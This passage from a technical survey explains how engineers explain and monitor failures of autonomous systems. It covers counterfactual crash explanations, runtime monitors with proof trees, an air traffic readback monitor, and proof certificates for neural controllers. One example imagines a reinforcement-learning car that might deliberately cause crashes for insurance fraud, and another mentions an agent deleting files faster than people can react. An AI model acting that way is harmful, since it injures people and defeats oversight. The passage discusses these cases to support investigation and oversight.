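With the last step, the guided algorithm found an explanation of the smallest size in every case. At this setting it saved simulations only on the more crowded tracks. With 100 test runs instead, it needed slightly fewer runs in total than the exhaustive search for nine obstacles (177 runs), but for 15 obstacles the last step had so many subsets to try that the total rose to 1,261.

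Two or three obstacles are much easier to think about than 15. But all 32 crashes involve one controller and one track shape, and no people read the explanations in the experiment. "Sufficient" also means less here than it did for the arbiter, where it covered every change to the other inputs. Here it means only that the chosen obstacles produce the crash when the other observed obstacles are removed. The method does not check whether putting one of the removed obstacles back might lead the car onto a safer path.

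### What would have prevented the failure?

Elimelech and colleagues plan to look for the smallest sets of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash, which they think may be better suited to explaining failures. DeCaF, a tool by Ghazal and colleagues, already does something similar with a machine's inputs. It trains a classifier to predict from the inputs whether a run will pass, uses the classifier to propose small changes to a failing run, and then tests each proposal in the simulator to determine whether the changed run passes.

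In the engine example, DeCaF changed three of the ten values. It lowered the throttle for the first seven seconds and again from about 36 seconds onward, and it raised the brake value between about 17 and 33 seconds. If the rule covers only the first ten seconds, as it does in the benchmark that Caldas and colleagues use, the two later changes came too late to affect the result.

The evaluation suggests that such surplus changes are common. The most successful version of DeCaF, which proposed the closest passing runs it had on record, repaired 82 per cent of failures on average across 402 failing runs. Ghazal and colleagues then undid the changes to one input at a time to see whether the failure came back. That version scored only 0.55 out of 1 on this test of necessity. Random search scored between 0.86 and 0.89 because it tended to change a single value, but it repaired only about half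 of the failures.

DeCaF also turns its repairs into general rules, such as "keep the throttle at or below 54.5 for the first seven seconds". When Ghazal and colleagues generated new inputs that obeyed these rules, 71 per cent passed with the most successful version of DeCaF. A single repaired run is a faithful explanation because the simulator has confirmed it, but the general rule is broader than the evidence supports. An overseer who treated it as a guarantee would be wrong about three times in ten.

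### When and where did the run go wrong?

Caldas and colleagues change the rule and keep the run fixed. In one of their examples, a car must increase its sideways distance within one second when another car cuts in closely. The other car tries to cut in twice, and the run violates the rule. Their tool generates many variants of the rule with different time windows, distances and connectives, and checks each one against the recorded run. It then learns a decision tree that separates the variants the run satisfies from those it violates.

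The tree shows that the run satisfies the rule if checking stops at about 4.7 seconds. The second attempt to cut in starts at 4.5 seconds, so the car must have responded properly to the first attempt but not to the second. This pointed to a software flag that marked an evasion as completed and was never reset. After Caldas and colleagues fixed the flag, the car satisfied the original rule. The variants of the rule are used only to diagnose the failure, not proposed as replacements.

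They tested the tool on 17 violations with two settings each, and in 29 of the 34 cases it produced a tree they could compare with an expert's. Of the other five cases, two gave trees with no content and three reached the five-day time limit. The expert was a co-author but worked without seeing the tool's output. On average across cases, the expert agreed with 98.8 per cent of the variants that the tool marked as satisfied, and the tool found 97.4 per cent of those that the expert marked as satisfied. The median diagnosis took 1.8 hours, nearly all of it spent checking variants. A faster checker cut one diagnosis from 8.8 hours to about two minutes, but it accepts a narrower range of rules.

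An engineer has to choose which parts of the rule the tool may vary. When Caldas and colleagues withheld an important threshold in one test, the tool returned an equally tidy tree based on a different threshold. In other tests it found no explanation. A clear diagnosis may therefore partly reflect which parts the engineer let the tool vary.

Finding the faulty part of the machine requires looking inside the control model. *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* (Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues, 2019) presents CPSDebug, a tool that does this for models built from connected blocks in the software Simulink. It records the model's internal signals during many test runs and looks for properties that hold in all the passing runs, such as "this mode is always 2 or 3". It then checks which of these properties the failing run violates, and when.

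Bartocci and colleagues made one position sensor fail at 2 seconds and its backup at 4 seconds in a model of an aircraft's elevator control with 426 signals. The tool CPSDebug had learned 96 properties from passing runs, and this run violated 17 of them, in two clusters at about those times. The first cluster pointed to the first faulty sensor, although the aircraft was still following the pilot's commands. Checking only the requirement that the aircraft follow those commands would not have revealed a problem until the second sensor failed.

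CPSDebug located three of four faults in two models, and in those three cases it cut the number of signals to inspect by 90 to 96 per cent. It missed an altered condition in a state machine because the change affected only timing, which the learned properties do not describe. Three engineers from industry reviewed some of the output. One found it potentially very useful and two found it somewhat useful, but two of the three could not clearly follow cause and effect. The engineers had received a description of the fault beforehand, so their answers do not show whether the tool would have helped them find it.

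The models in the CPSDebug study contain state machines and lookup tables, whose signals have meaningful names. A neural controller would probably appear as a single block. CPSDebug could show that the readings going into the block were already abnormal, so the network would not be blamed for a broken sensor. If the readings were normal but the steering was abnormal, CPSDebug could only list unusual values of internal units that have no agreed meaning.

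### Questioning a car after an accident

After a real accident, investigators may also need to know why a machine acted as it did, because the law usually treats deliberate harm more severely than an honest mistake. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool for such investigations, and demonstrates it on a simulated car trained to drive by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. The car enters a junction without the right of way while another car is signalling a right turn. The other car drives straight on, and they collide.

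Judson and colleagues consider three readings of the car's behaviour. The car may have been reasonable and relied on the turn signal, impatient and ignored the risk, or pathological and looking for chances to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. The reasonable and pathological cars both fit the same verbal explanation, that a crash seemed unlikely and driving on led towards the destination. Two questions about situations that never happened can distinguish all three.

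| Reading | Might the car have stayed put if the turn signal had been different? | Would the car have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | yes | no |
| Impatient | no | no |
| Pathological | no | yes |

The investigator starts from the car's log and asks what the car did, or what it could have done if some of the logged values were different. If the log records the other car at position 1.376, for example, the investigator can ask about every position from 1.0 to 1.5. The tool translates the possible paths through the car's program into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. For a "might" question, the tool checks whether at least one situation in the range leads to the action and, if so, gives an example. For a "would" question, it checks whether every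 situation does and, if not, gives an exception.

The solver covers the whole range, so a "no" to a "might" question is a proof, unlike a search that finds nothing. The proof assumes that the investigator has the program itself, that the log is accurate, and that the program always responds to the same input in the same way. The answers concern only what the car would have decided at that moment, because soid does not model how the traffic would have reacted.

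Analysing the whole program is useful because the fault may lie outside the learned part. In another example from Judson and colleagues, a program misclassifies a health risk because its code calls a decision model incorrectly, although the model works as intended. In both examples, soid supplies only the answers to the questions. A person must judge which interpretation fits those answers, and this judgement can justify holding an owner or operator responsible, as Judson (2024) explains.

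### What the explanations leave out about the network

An overseer who knows that two particular obstacles are enough to cause a crash can keep the car away from similar layouts, add them to the test suite or use them in training. But any controller that drove the same way in the same simulations, even a hand-written one, would get the same explanation. The explanation does not show whether the network failed to detect an obstacle in the scan, detected it but steered too late, or learned in training to pass too close. Each fault would probably need a different repair.

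Even soid, which can analyze the network's calculations, returns only the resulting actions. It can show that the car would have stopped if the turn signal had been different, but not how the network represents turn signals or whether it would respond to them correctly at an unfamiliar junction.

This matters most after retraining. If the new network gets past the two obstacles, the overseer knows that this crash is gone, but cannot tell from one successful replay whether the network has learned to keep a safer distance everywhere or only to handle this layout. To find out, the overseer has to vary the layout. The overseer also has to search for failures again, because retraining may have introduced new ones.

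## What can a runtime monitor tell the person watching?

Simulation and replay help before a machine goes into service or after it has failed. While the machine is running, the overseer has a runtime monitor, which must evaluate the run before it ends.

### Reading events one at a time

Many monitors rewrite the rule after every event so that it describes what the rest of the run must still do. *Computer Says No* (Francalanza and Cini, 2020) illustrates this with a traffic light and the rule "green until orange". While the light is green, the same rule applies to the rest of the run. If the light turns orange, the run has satisfied the rule and nothing remains to check. If it turns red first, the run has broken the rule, and no later event can change that.

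After two greens, the monitor cannot answer yes or no, because the next light may be orange or red. It therefore needs a third verdict, "not yet decided". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defines the verdict as "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the rule, "violated" if every continuation breaks it, and "not yet decided" otherwise. "Satisfied" and "violated" are therefore final. A monitor without the third verdict would have to report a violation at the first green and withdraw it when the light turned orange.

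A monitor cannot always work out the verdict on a rule from the verdicts on its parts. For example, every run satisfies "the lamp is eventually on or the lamp is eventually off", so the correct verdict is "satisfied" before the first event arrives, even though both halves are still undecided. Recognising such cases can take a lot of computation. A monitor that uses quicker checks may stay undecided longer than necessary, but its final verdicts are correct.

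### Thirty seconds to read back an instruction

Suppose a controller tells flight AZA545 to descend to flight level 120 (roughly 12,000 feet). Under the air traffic rule from the first section, the crew must read the instruction back within thirty seconds. The table follows an example from Luvini and colleagues.

| Time since the instruction | Readback so far | This instruction | The whole rule |
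|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | none | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 8 seconds | correct | obligation met | not yet decided |
| 31 seconds | none | deadline missed | violated |

After the timely readback, the rule as a whole is still undecided because it begins with "always", and the crew could fail to answer a later instruction. The rule becomes "satisfied" only when the recording ends. In the last row, silence produces no event for the monitor to react to, so the monitor adds an empty observation with the current time to the trace, which shows that the deadline has passed.

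Luvini and colleagues chose the thirty-second deadline, guided by statistics on pilots' response times, because the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization require the readback but set no deadline for it. A crew that answers after 35 seconds has violated their formula but not necessarily the official procedure.

### How well the monitor worked on real traffic

Luvini and colleagues' monitor must build a trace before it can apply such a rule to speech. A speech recogniser transcribes the radio, and a language model turns each transcript into a fact from a fixed vocabulary, such as "controller instructs AZA545 to descend to level 120". The program then matches the call sign to an aircraft, merges these facts with the positions that aircraft broadcast, and evaluates the formulas.

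The test on real traffic used recordings of the busiest hour on each of three days in 2022 at Allegheny County Airport, near Pittsburgh. The researchers annotated the recordings without looking at the monitor's output and found 12 violations, mostly of readback rules. The table compares three ways of parsing the transcripts. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the monitor found.

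| Language model | Precision | Recall | Median time per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, answering directly | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.6 seconds |
| Larger model, reasoning first | 0.78 | 0.58 | 38 seconds |
| Smaller model, answering directly | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.3 seconds |

The best result corresponds to finding 11 of the 12 violations, with three false alarms. With so few violations, one more miss would have lowered recall to 0.83. Luvini and colleagues recommend the smaller model for live use because it is faster, but it found only eight violations and raised six false alarms. An overseer watching live would therefore get worse information than an investigator reviewing the recording later.

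The errors come from the steps before the formulas. Luvini and colleagues also built 1,495 artificial situations from real events, for example by deleting a response or delaying it until half a second after the deadline. The monitor's logic gave the expected verdict in every one. This confirms that the program correctly implements the tested formulas, which cover five of the eight families of rules. On real traffic, the verdicts also depend on the radio channel, the speech recogniser and the language model.

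### From a verdict to a proof tree

Now suppose the crew of AZA545 answers after 14 seconds but reads back level 110. The formula requires the instruction and the readback to name the same level, so the verdict after thirty seconds is "violated", just as it would be if the crew had not answered. The controller needs to know which of these happened, because a silent crew may not have heard the instruction, whereas this crew may be about to fly to the wrong level. The evidence that comes with the verdict is of limited help, since the earliest failing position in the trace is the instruction itself, which identifies the obligation but not what the crew said.

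A user given the whole trace would have to work out which part of a compound rule failed, and at which repetition. Francalanza and Cini call this particularly unfortunate because the monitor has often already done the same reasoning to reach its verdict. They propose returning that reasoning as a proof tree, in which each conclusion rests on simpler ones, down to facts in the trace. For the wrong readback, with no other events before the deadline, the tree has six steps.

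| Step | Conclusion | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller gives the instruction at 0 seconds | the trace contains it |
| 2 | There is no readback of level 120 at 0 seconds | the trace contains none |
| 3 | There is no readback of level 120 at 14 seconds | the trace contains none |
| 4 | There is no readback of level 120 within thirty seconds | steps 2 and 3 cover every observation in that time |
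| 5 | "If instruction, then readback within thirty seconds" fails at 0 seconds | steps 1 and 4 |
| 6 | The "always" rule fails | step 5, since one failure is enough |

Step 3 points the controller to the observation at 14 seconds, where the log contains the readback of level 110. The tree also shows why it takes more steps to prove that a readback is missing than that one occurred. One correct readback is enough to prove that the crew met the deadline, but proving a violation requires a step for every observation within the thirty seconds, or about thirty nearly identical steps if position reports arrive every second.

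Francalanza and Cini's proof system has separate rules for proving that a trace satisfies a formula and that it violates one. A trace satisfies "green until orange" if the light is orange now, or if it is green now and the rest of the trace satisfies the formula. A trace violates the formula if the light is neither green nor orange now, or if it is not orange now and the rest of the trace violates the formula. The proof that green followed by red violates the formula uses the second violation rule at green and the first at red.

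For a trace of two greens, the derivation reaches the end with a step still open. This unfinished derivation is the "not yet decided" verdict, and the monitor can keep it and extend it when the next event arrives. An attempt to prove that green followed by orange violates the formula fails at the orange, before the trace ends. No later event could complete it, so the monitor discards it.

Francalanza and Cini prove that a finished derivation holds for every continuation of the trace, and that the search for one always stops. However, the system misses some early verdicts. For example, before the first event it cannot derive "the light is red or not red", although this is always true.

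### Choosing and checking the tree

Francalanza and Cini's logic has no deadlines. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, Lima, Herasimau and colleagues present Explanator2, a monitor that handles deadlines and rules about the past. Its proof rules cite all the relevant moments at once, as step 4 does above, while Francalanza and Cini's rules go through the trace one event at a time. Lima and colleagues believe their approach is easier to understand because it matches how people think about the operators, but they support this with worked examples rather than a test with readers.

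The same verdict often has several proofs, and Explanator2 returns one with the fewest steps. That proof is faithful, but it may leave out something that the repair needs. In one example, a rule requires two signals, b and c, to have been on together recently, with another signal on ever since. One proof of the violation takes nine steps, and two others take six. The six-step proofs differ only at two moments when both b and c were off. One cites the missing b there, and the other cites the missing c, because either absence is enough for a proof. An engineer who reads only the proof that cites b and restores that signal will find that the rule still fails because c is still off.

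Explanator2 presents its trees as an interactive table, with a row for each moment and a column for each part of the rule. Clicking a verdict highlights the entries that justify it, so the user can follow one branch without reading the others.

Each tree is also a certificate. Explanator2 can pass it to a separate checker, which checks that every step follows from the proof rules and the trace. Lima and colleagues verified this checker in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Running the checker slows monitoring.

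Real logs contain many aircraft and many levels, so the air traffic monitor generates a separate formula for each combination that occurs in the recording. A more expressive logic can state the rule once, with variables for the aircraft and the level, and the monitor then reports which values break it. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel add a proof tree to each of these answers. Their tool, WhyMon, needs only finitely many trees to cover infinitely many possible values, because values that behave alike in the log can share a tree, such as all the levels that never appear in it. A checker verified in Isabelle can check these trees too.

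### Tracing a bad value through a program

A proof tree stops at the recorded facts. Suppose a program sets x to 6 and then sets a temperature to x + 5, and a rule requires the temperature to stay below 10. The tree ends with the recorded value of 11, but the programmer wants to know where the 11 came from.

*Diagnosing Violations of State-based Specifications in iCFTL* (Stratan, Mandrioli and Bianculli, 2025) presents a tool that traces such values back through the program. Before the run, the tool works backwards through the code from the variable in the rule to find the statements that could affect it, including those in other procedures. It makes the program log these statements as they execute. If the run breaks the rule, the diagnosis contains the logged statements that contributed to the bad value. In the example, it contains both assignments.

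Stratan and colleagues tested the tool on 112 rules for ten open-source projects. They wrote the rules themselves so that the projects' own tests would break them, and 92 of the rules concern a single collection of robotics programs. They report that the tool cuts the lines a programmer must inspect by at least 90 per cent, which they calculate as

1 − (lines in the diagnosis / all lines in the program)

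A 25-line diagnosis of a 100-line program would be a reduction of 75 per cent. The reduction exceeded 90 per cent for 102 of the 112 rules. However, no programmers took part, and the reduction is calculated as if they would read the entire program without the tool. Most would probably start at the failing line and work backwards, so the real reduction is likely to be smaller.

A diagnosis that misses relevant lines also scores better under the formula, because it is shorter. Stratan and colleagues checked for omissions by comparing the statements the tool selected with a list they had compiled by hand. Nearly all the selected statements were relevant, but the tool missed more relevant statements the further it had to search. Within the procedure where the violation occurred, it found over 90 per cent of the relevant statements for 95 of the rules, but across the whole program it did so for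 only 45. The tool does not track global variables, class variables or individual list elements, so it cannot follow a value that passes through one of them. A programmer who finds no fault among the selected statements should therefore check the rest of the program.

### Rules that no monitor can decide

A monitor can never decide some rules, however long it runs. One example, from Amjad and colleagues, is "every request is eventually acknowledged". Only an infinite run can break this rule, as with the lasso counterexamples, and no finite run can confirm it because a later request may go unacknowledged.

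A deadline solves part of the problem. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a test that involves counting negations. Since "always p" means "not eventually not p", the rule about requests becomes

not eventually (request and not eventually acknowledged)

In the rule about requests, the first "eventually" is under one "not" and the second is under two. Amara and colleagues prove that a monitor can detect every violation of a rule if each "eventually" or "until" without a deadline is under an odd number of negations, and every satisfaction if each is under an even number. The rule about requests has one of each, so neither guarantee applies. If the acknowledgement must come within thirty seconds, the second "eventually" has a deadline and no longer counts, so a monitor can detect every violation. The readback rule has this form.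 But adding the deadline changes the rule, because an acknowledgement after 31 seconds satisfies the original and breaks the new version.

Other rules become undecidable partway through a run. Suppose a drone must either land at its second step or report its position infinitely many times. If it lands at the second step, the monitor can report "satisfied", but otherwise no finite log can show whether it followed the rule. The overseer would then see "not yet decided" both before the second step and forever after it, unless the monitor also reports that waiting has become pointless.

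### A correct proof of something that did not happen

The proof-tree checker compares the tree with the trace, but it cannot check whether the trace records what actually happened. Suppose the crew of AZA545 correctly read back level 120, but the speech recogniser transcribed it as 110. The six-step tree would stay the same, and the checker would accept it because step 3 would still match the trace, even though the conclusion that the crew broke the rule would be false.

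Missing records have a similar effect. The air traffic monitor discards transmissions it cannot interpret or match to an aircraft. If it discards a garbled readback, the trace is the same as if the crew had stayed silent, so the monitor reports a violation with a valid derivation.

*SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detection systems treat time and evidence, distinguishes checking a single output from establishing that the output describes what happened. It cites WhyMon's checked proof trees as an example of checking an output. Establishing that the output describes what happened requires assumptions about the sensors, the clocks and anyone who could tamper with the records. The survey audited 38 papers on intrusion detectors, of which 28 assumed the recorded evidence was trustworthy or left tampering out of scope. None stated which conclusions would still hold if records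 were deleted, delayed or forged.

If the trace contains a timely readback, further true records cannot overturn the conclusion that the crew answered in time. But the conclusion that nobody answered depends on having every record from those thirty seconds, and a single readback record that arrives late can overturn it. The monitor's "violated" verdict is therefore final only if no more records from that period can arrive.

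Clocks add another source of error. If two recorders can each be off by two seconds, events that appear 31 seconds apart may be anywhere from 27 to 35 seconds apart, so the log cannot show whether the crew met the deadline. Clock errors can be much larger. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74 per cent had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock.

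### When the alarm comes too late

The readback monitor cannot report silence until thirty seconds have passed, and by then an aircraft may have flown several kilometres. A shorter deadline would raise the alarm sooner, but it would also produce alarms about crews who were about to answer.

Luvini and colleagues replayed two fatal accidents to find out how much warning their monitor could have given. Over Überlingen in 2002, one aircraft's collision-avoidance system told the crew to climb while they were descending on a controller's instruction. In the replay, the monitor allowed the crew five seconds to respond and then raised an alarm, 31 seconds before the mid-air collision. In Lexington in 2006, the crew of Comair 5191 took off from the wrong runway. For that accident, the monitor raised an alarm 19 seconds before impact.

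An earlier alarm was possible at Lexington. At 71 seconds before the impact, the aircraft crossed the line where it should have stopped, but the reconstructed position data did not confirm that it was on the runway until 36 seconds later. The monitor also flagged, 77 seconds before the impact, that the takeoff clearance did not name a runway. But clearances were not required to name one in 2006, so a monitor using the rules of the time would not have raised this alarm.

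These margins are probably optimistic. The traces came from official accident reports, so the test involved no speech-recognition errors or false alarms. The margins also run until the impact, not until the last moment when the crew could have prevented it. In that time, a controller would have to notice the alarm, decide whether to believe it and radio the crew, who would then have to act. Luvini and colleagues did not test the monitor with controllers, and they say such tests must come before it goes into operation.

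A controller has no time to study a proof tree during those 19 seconds. They need one line, such as "Comair 191: cleared for runway 22, taking off from 26", and can examine the derivation afterwards. When a harmful action takes effect almost at once, as it can when a software agent deletes files, a person can't react in time even to one line, and only a mechanism that blocks the action beforehand can prevent the harm.

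## What does a proof certificate explain?

If a harmful action takes effect too quickly for anyone to stop it, the overseer needs evidence beforehand that no run of the system leads to it. Of the three kinds of explanation, only a proof certificate covers every run of the model.

### Why "satisfied" needs evidence too

When a tool reports a violation, it can return a counterexample that anyone can replay. A bare verdict of "satisfied" doesn't show whether the tool searched everything or skipped the bad run because of a bug. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is a real risk with tools that verify neural networks. They process huge numbers of equations in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, and researchers have already found multiple errors in these tools.

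The rules of the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reflect this imbalance. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers replay through the network. The tool that reports "satisfied" doesn't have to supply any evidence, so a wrong "satisfied" earns full points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

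Certifying algorithms remove this imbalance by returning every answer with a witness that is easy to check. Suppose a program has to seat wedding guests at two tables so that no one sits with an enemy. If it finds a seating plan, the plan is the witness. If it reports that no plan exists, the witness is a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom is an enemy of the next. Neighbours in the ring must sit at different tables, so the tables must alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of guests. Such a ring exists whenever the seating is impossible, so the program can always supply one. The ring is also a good explanation because it shows the host which guests cause the problem.

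Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies the same idea to software from untrusted sources. As *BlockCert* (2025) summarises it, the producer ships the code with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys a safety rule, and the host checks the proof before running the code. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the host does not need to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the code, either the proof no longer fits and the host rejects the code, or the altered code still obeys the rule.

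The producer can even be an AI agent. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote checkers for the answers of logical solvers, and the proof assistant Isabelle verified the checkers. The checkers then certified all 3,726 solver answers used to verify 20 of the project's own software packages. When the researchers planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack. The surrounding tools, which enforce the process, had six gaps that the researchers then fixed.

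### Three checks for infinitely many runs

Suppose a hovering drone has to stay near a target. Let x be its distance from the target in metres, with a minus sign if it is to the left. At every step the controller halves the distance, and the wind then pushes the drone by up to 1 metre in either direction:

next x = 0.5x + d, where |d| ≤ 1

The drone starts with |x| ≤ 1. Walls on both sides make |x| > 3 unsafe. The certificate is the invariant |x| ≤ 2, which needs the same three checks as the robot's invariant in the first section.

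1. The invariant holds at the start, because |x| ≤ 1 implies |x| ≤ 2.
2. Every step preserves it. If |x| is at most 2, halving brings it to at most 1 and the wind adds at most 1, and 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2.
3. It implies safety, because a drone within 2 metres of the target is not more than 3 metres away.

These checks cover runs of any length and every pattern of wind. They also show why the drone is safe. The controller's pull grows with distance while the wind's push does not, and at 2 metres the pull equals the wind's strongest push. If the drone starts at 1 metre and the wind always pushes it outwards at full strength, it moves to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, getting closer to 2 without reaching it.

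A reader can also use the certificate to answer new questions. If gusts could push the drone by 1.5 metres, the invariant |x| ≤ 3 would still just hold, since 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 = 3. A steady wind any stronger than that would eventually carry the drone into a wall. A thousand simulated flights in winds of up to 1 metre would not have revealed this limit.

### Proofs that need less insight

Finding the invariant can take insight. A method called k-induction often avoids the need for one by assuming more about the past. It requires the safety rule to hold in the first k states of every run, and to hold in the next state whenever it has held in k states in a row.

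For the repaired warehouse robot, the rule "the gate is open whenever the robot is on the crossing" cannot be proved with k = 1 because of the two unreachable states that the invariant excludes. With k = 2, the tool also checks the previous state.

In one of these states, the robot is off the crossing and holds the lock while the gate is closed. The robot can get there only by leaving the crossing while the gate is closed, so the rule was already broken one step earlier. In the other state, the robot is on the crossing and the gate is open, but the lock is free. Only opening the gate leads there. Either the gate was closed before, which broke the rule, or it was already open and nothing changed. The tool can ignore steps that change nothing, because a shortest path to a violation never visits the same state twice. The proof therefore succeeds with k = 2.

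A program can easily repeat this check, but the certificate contains only the rule and the number 2. It omits the fact that the lock keeps the gate open, which is the point of the repair. The invariant in the first section took more effort to find, and it explains much more.

Real drones move continuously, so they have no "next state". For such machines, engineers use a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state. B must be zero or less at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and the motion must never take it from zero or less to above zero. Suppose the drone's velocity is −x + d, with d again at most 1 in size, and B is x² − 4. B is at most −3 at the start and above 5 in the unsafe region. It is zero at x = 2 and x = −2. The velocity is at most −2 + 1 = −1 at x = 2 and at least 2 − 1 = 1 at x = −2, so at both points the drone is moving back towards the target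 and cannot cross.

### What must be proved about a neural controller

Now replace 0.5x with a neural network N:

next x = N(x) + d

The checks on the start and on safety don't involve the controller, so they stay the same. The check on steps becomes the requirement that |N(x)| ≤ 1 for every x with |x| ≤ 2. This requirement concerns a single pass through the network and doesn't involve time, because the invariant already holds throughout a run of any length.

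A trained network is unlikely to meet this requirement exactly. If engineers trained it to imitate 0.5x and it returned 1.01 at x = 2, the wind could carry the drone to 2.01 and the proof would fail, even though the drone might be safe. The engineers could use the looser invariant |x| ≤ 2.5, which requires the network to satisfy |N(x)| ≤ 1.5 for |x| ≤ 2.5. Since 0.5x only reaches 1.25 on that range, the network can be wrong by up to 0.25.

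Testing many values of x cannot prove this. Because exact verification is typically intractable, verifiers instead compute bounds that hold for a whole range of inputs, as Kwiatkowska (2025) explains in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, works this way. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it tries to prove that a function F is positive everywhere in a box of inputs. For the drone, F would be 1.5 − N(x) for one direction and 1.5 + N(x) for the other.

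The tool constructs a linear function that is never above F on the box. If its lowest value on the box is positive, F is positive everywhere on the box. If not, the tool splits the box and tries again, because a linear function can follow F more closely on a smaller box. For example, the lowest value might be −0.2 on the range from −2.5 to 2.5, which doesn't show whether F is positive. On the two halves it might be 0.05 and 0.1, which proves that F is positive on the whole range. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

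When a proof fails, engineers need to know which inputs it fails for. Kwiatkowska describes methods that work backwards from the required output to a region of inputs for which the network provably produces that output, and that estimate how much of the input range this region covers. Covering 99 per cent of the range would not prove the drone safe, because the wind might push it to a distance in the remaining 1 per cent, but the engineers would know which distances to examine or retrain on.

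### Certificates that are themselves networks

The drone's certificate is easy to guess because x is a single number. Few people could guess a suitable boundary for a machine with a dozen variables, so researchers often train a second network as the barrier function. Training penalises this network at each sampled state where it breaks one of the three conditions, for instance by returning a positive number at a starting state.

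A verifier must then check the conditions for all states, not just the sampled ones. The formulation in the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial allows this because F can combine any functions that the tool supports, including the controller, the machine's equations of motion and the barrier network. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, it is added to the training data and training resumes. This repeats until the verifier proves all three conditions or the engineers run out of time.

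Safety does not depend on how the certificate was produced. If the verifier is sound, it will reject a badly trained barrier network, so bad training wastes time but does not mislead anyone.

The form of a certificate greatly affects how much it explains. A reader can see where the 2 in |x| ≤ 2 comes from, but a barrier network is a long list of weights. An engineer can draw the network's boundary and see which states are safe when there are two variables, but with twelve, a drawing can show only slices of it. The overseer now has a second network that nobody can interpret in addition to the original, although the second comes with a proof of what it does.

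### Proofs from the verifier itself

The proofs for the drone and the barrier network both depend on the verifier being correct. Isac and colleagues changed this for Marabou, a neural network verifier, by making it return a proof whenever it reports that a property is satisfied.

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive (on) and 0 otherwise (off). Once a tool fixes which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations. Isac and colleagues illustrate the resulting proof with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂. The second receives −2 times the first neuron's output, and its output is the network's output. The question is whether that output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5.

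| Case | What would have to be true | Why it is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | x₁ − x₂ is 0 or less | x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
| First on, second off | The result is at least 0.25 | A neuron that is off outputs 0 |
| Both on | −2(x₁ − x₂) is 0 or more | −2(x₁ − x₂) is at most −2 |

These cases form the leaves of a proof tree, and each leaf contains a small certificate. For the last row, the certificate says how to combine the limits on the inputs. Since x₁ is at least 2, −x₁ is at most −2, and x₂ is at most 1. Doubling both inequalities and adding them gives

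−2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ −4 + 2 = −2

The certificate is just the two multipliers, 2 and 2. The checker confirms the three conditions that *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists: neither multiplier is negative, the combination gives the right expression, and the total is low enough. Farkas' lemma, the theorem behind the drone crash certificates in the second section, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that with d variables, a certificate needs at most d + 1 of the constraints. It also writes the multipliers as exact fractions, so the checker makes no rounding errors.

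Isac and colleagues tested Marabou on 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, checking four properties of each. Marabou reported no violation for 113 of the 180 combinations, and its proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of these leaves, spread across 16 proofs. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, but some of its proofs contained errors that would have gone unnoticed without the checker. Producing the proofs increased the running time by only 5.7 per cent on average.

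A proof certificate reduces how much software users must trust, but they must still trust some of it. In that version, Marabou simplified each problem before recording the proof, so checking the proof would not reveal an error in the simplification. The checker also used floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this with a new checker whose core has been formally proved sound. The new checker accepted every proof in its test, as Marabou's own checker had.

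The proofs can also become very long. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This probably cannot be avoided in general because, according to Isac and colleagues, short proofs for every such problem would imply that NP equals coNP, which few computer scientists expect to be true.

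The proof for the tiny network is short enough for a reader to see that, for these inputs, the second neuron is always off and the result is always 0. The collision-avoidance proofs average about 13,000 leaves each. Every leaf is a calculation like the one above, but no one could read them all and understand why the aircraft are safe.

### Reading a proof at the right level

Mitsch would reply that nobody has to read a proof at its most detailed level. In KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for machines that combine software with physical motion, the whole safety argument can appear as a single induction step with its invariant. A reader who doubts the step can expand it into smaller ones, down to the basic axioms. The reader can also try a different invariant in the same proof to see how the argument could be stronger. Other certificates also serve as instructions. For instance, a strategy for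 avoiding collisions specifies how fast an aircraft must climb when another aircraft is in a certain region.

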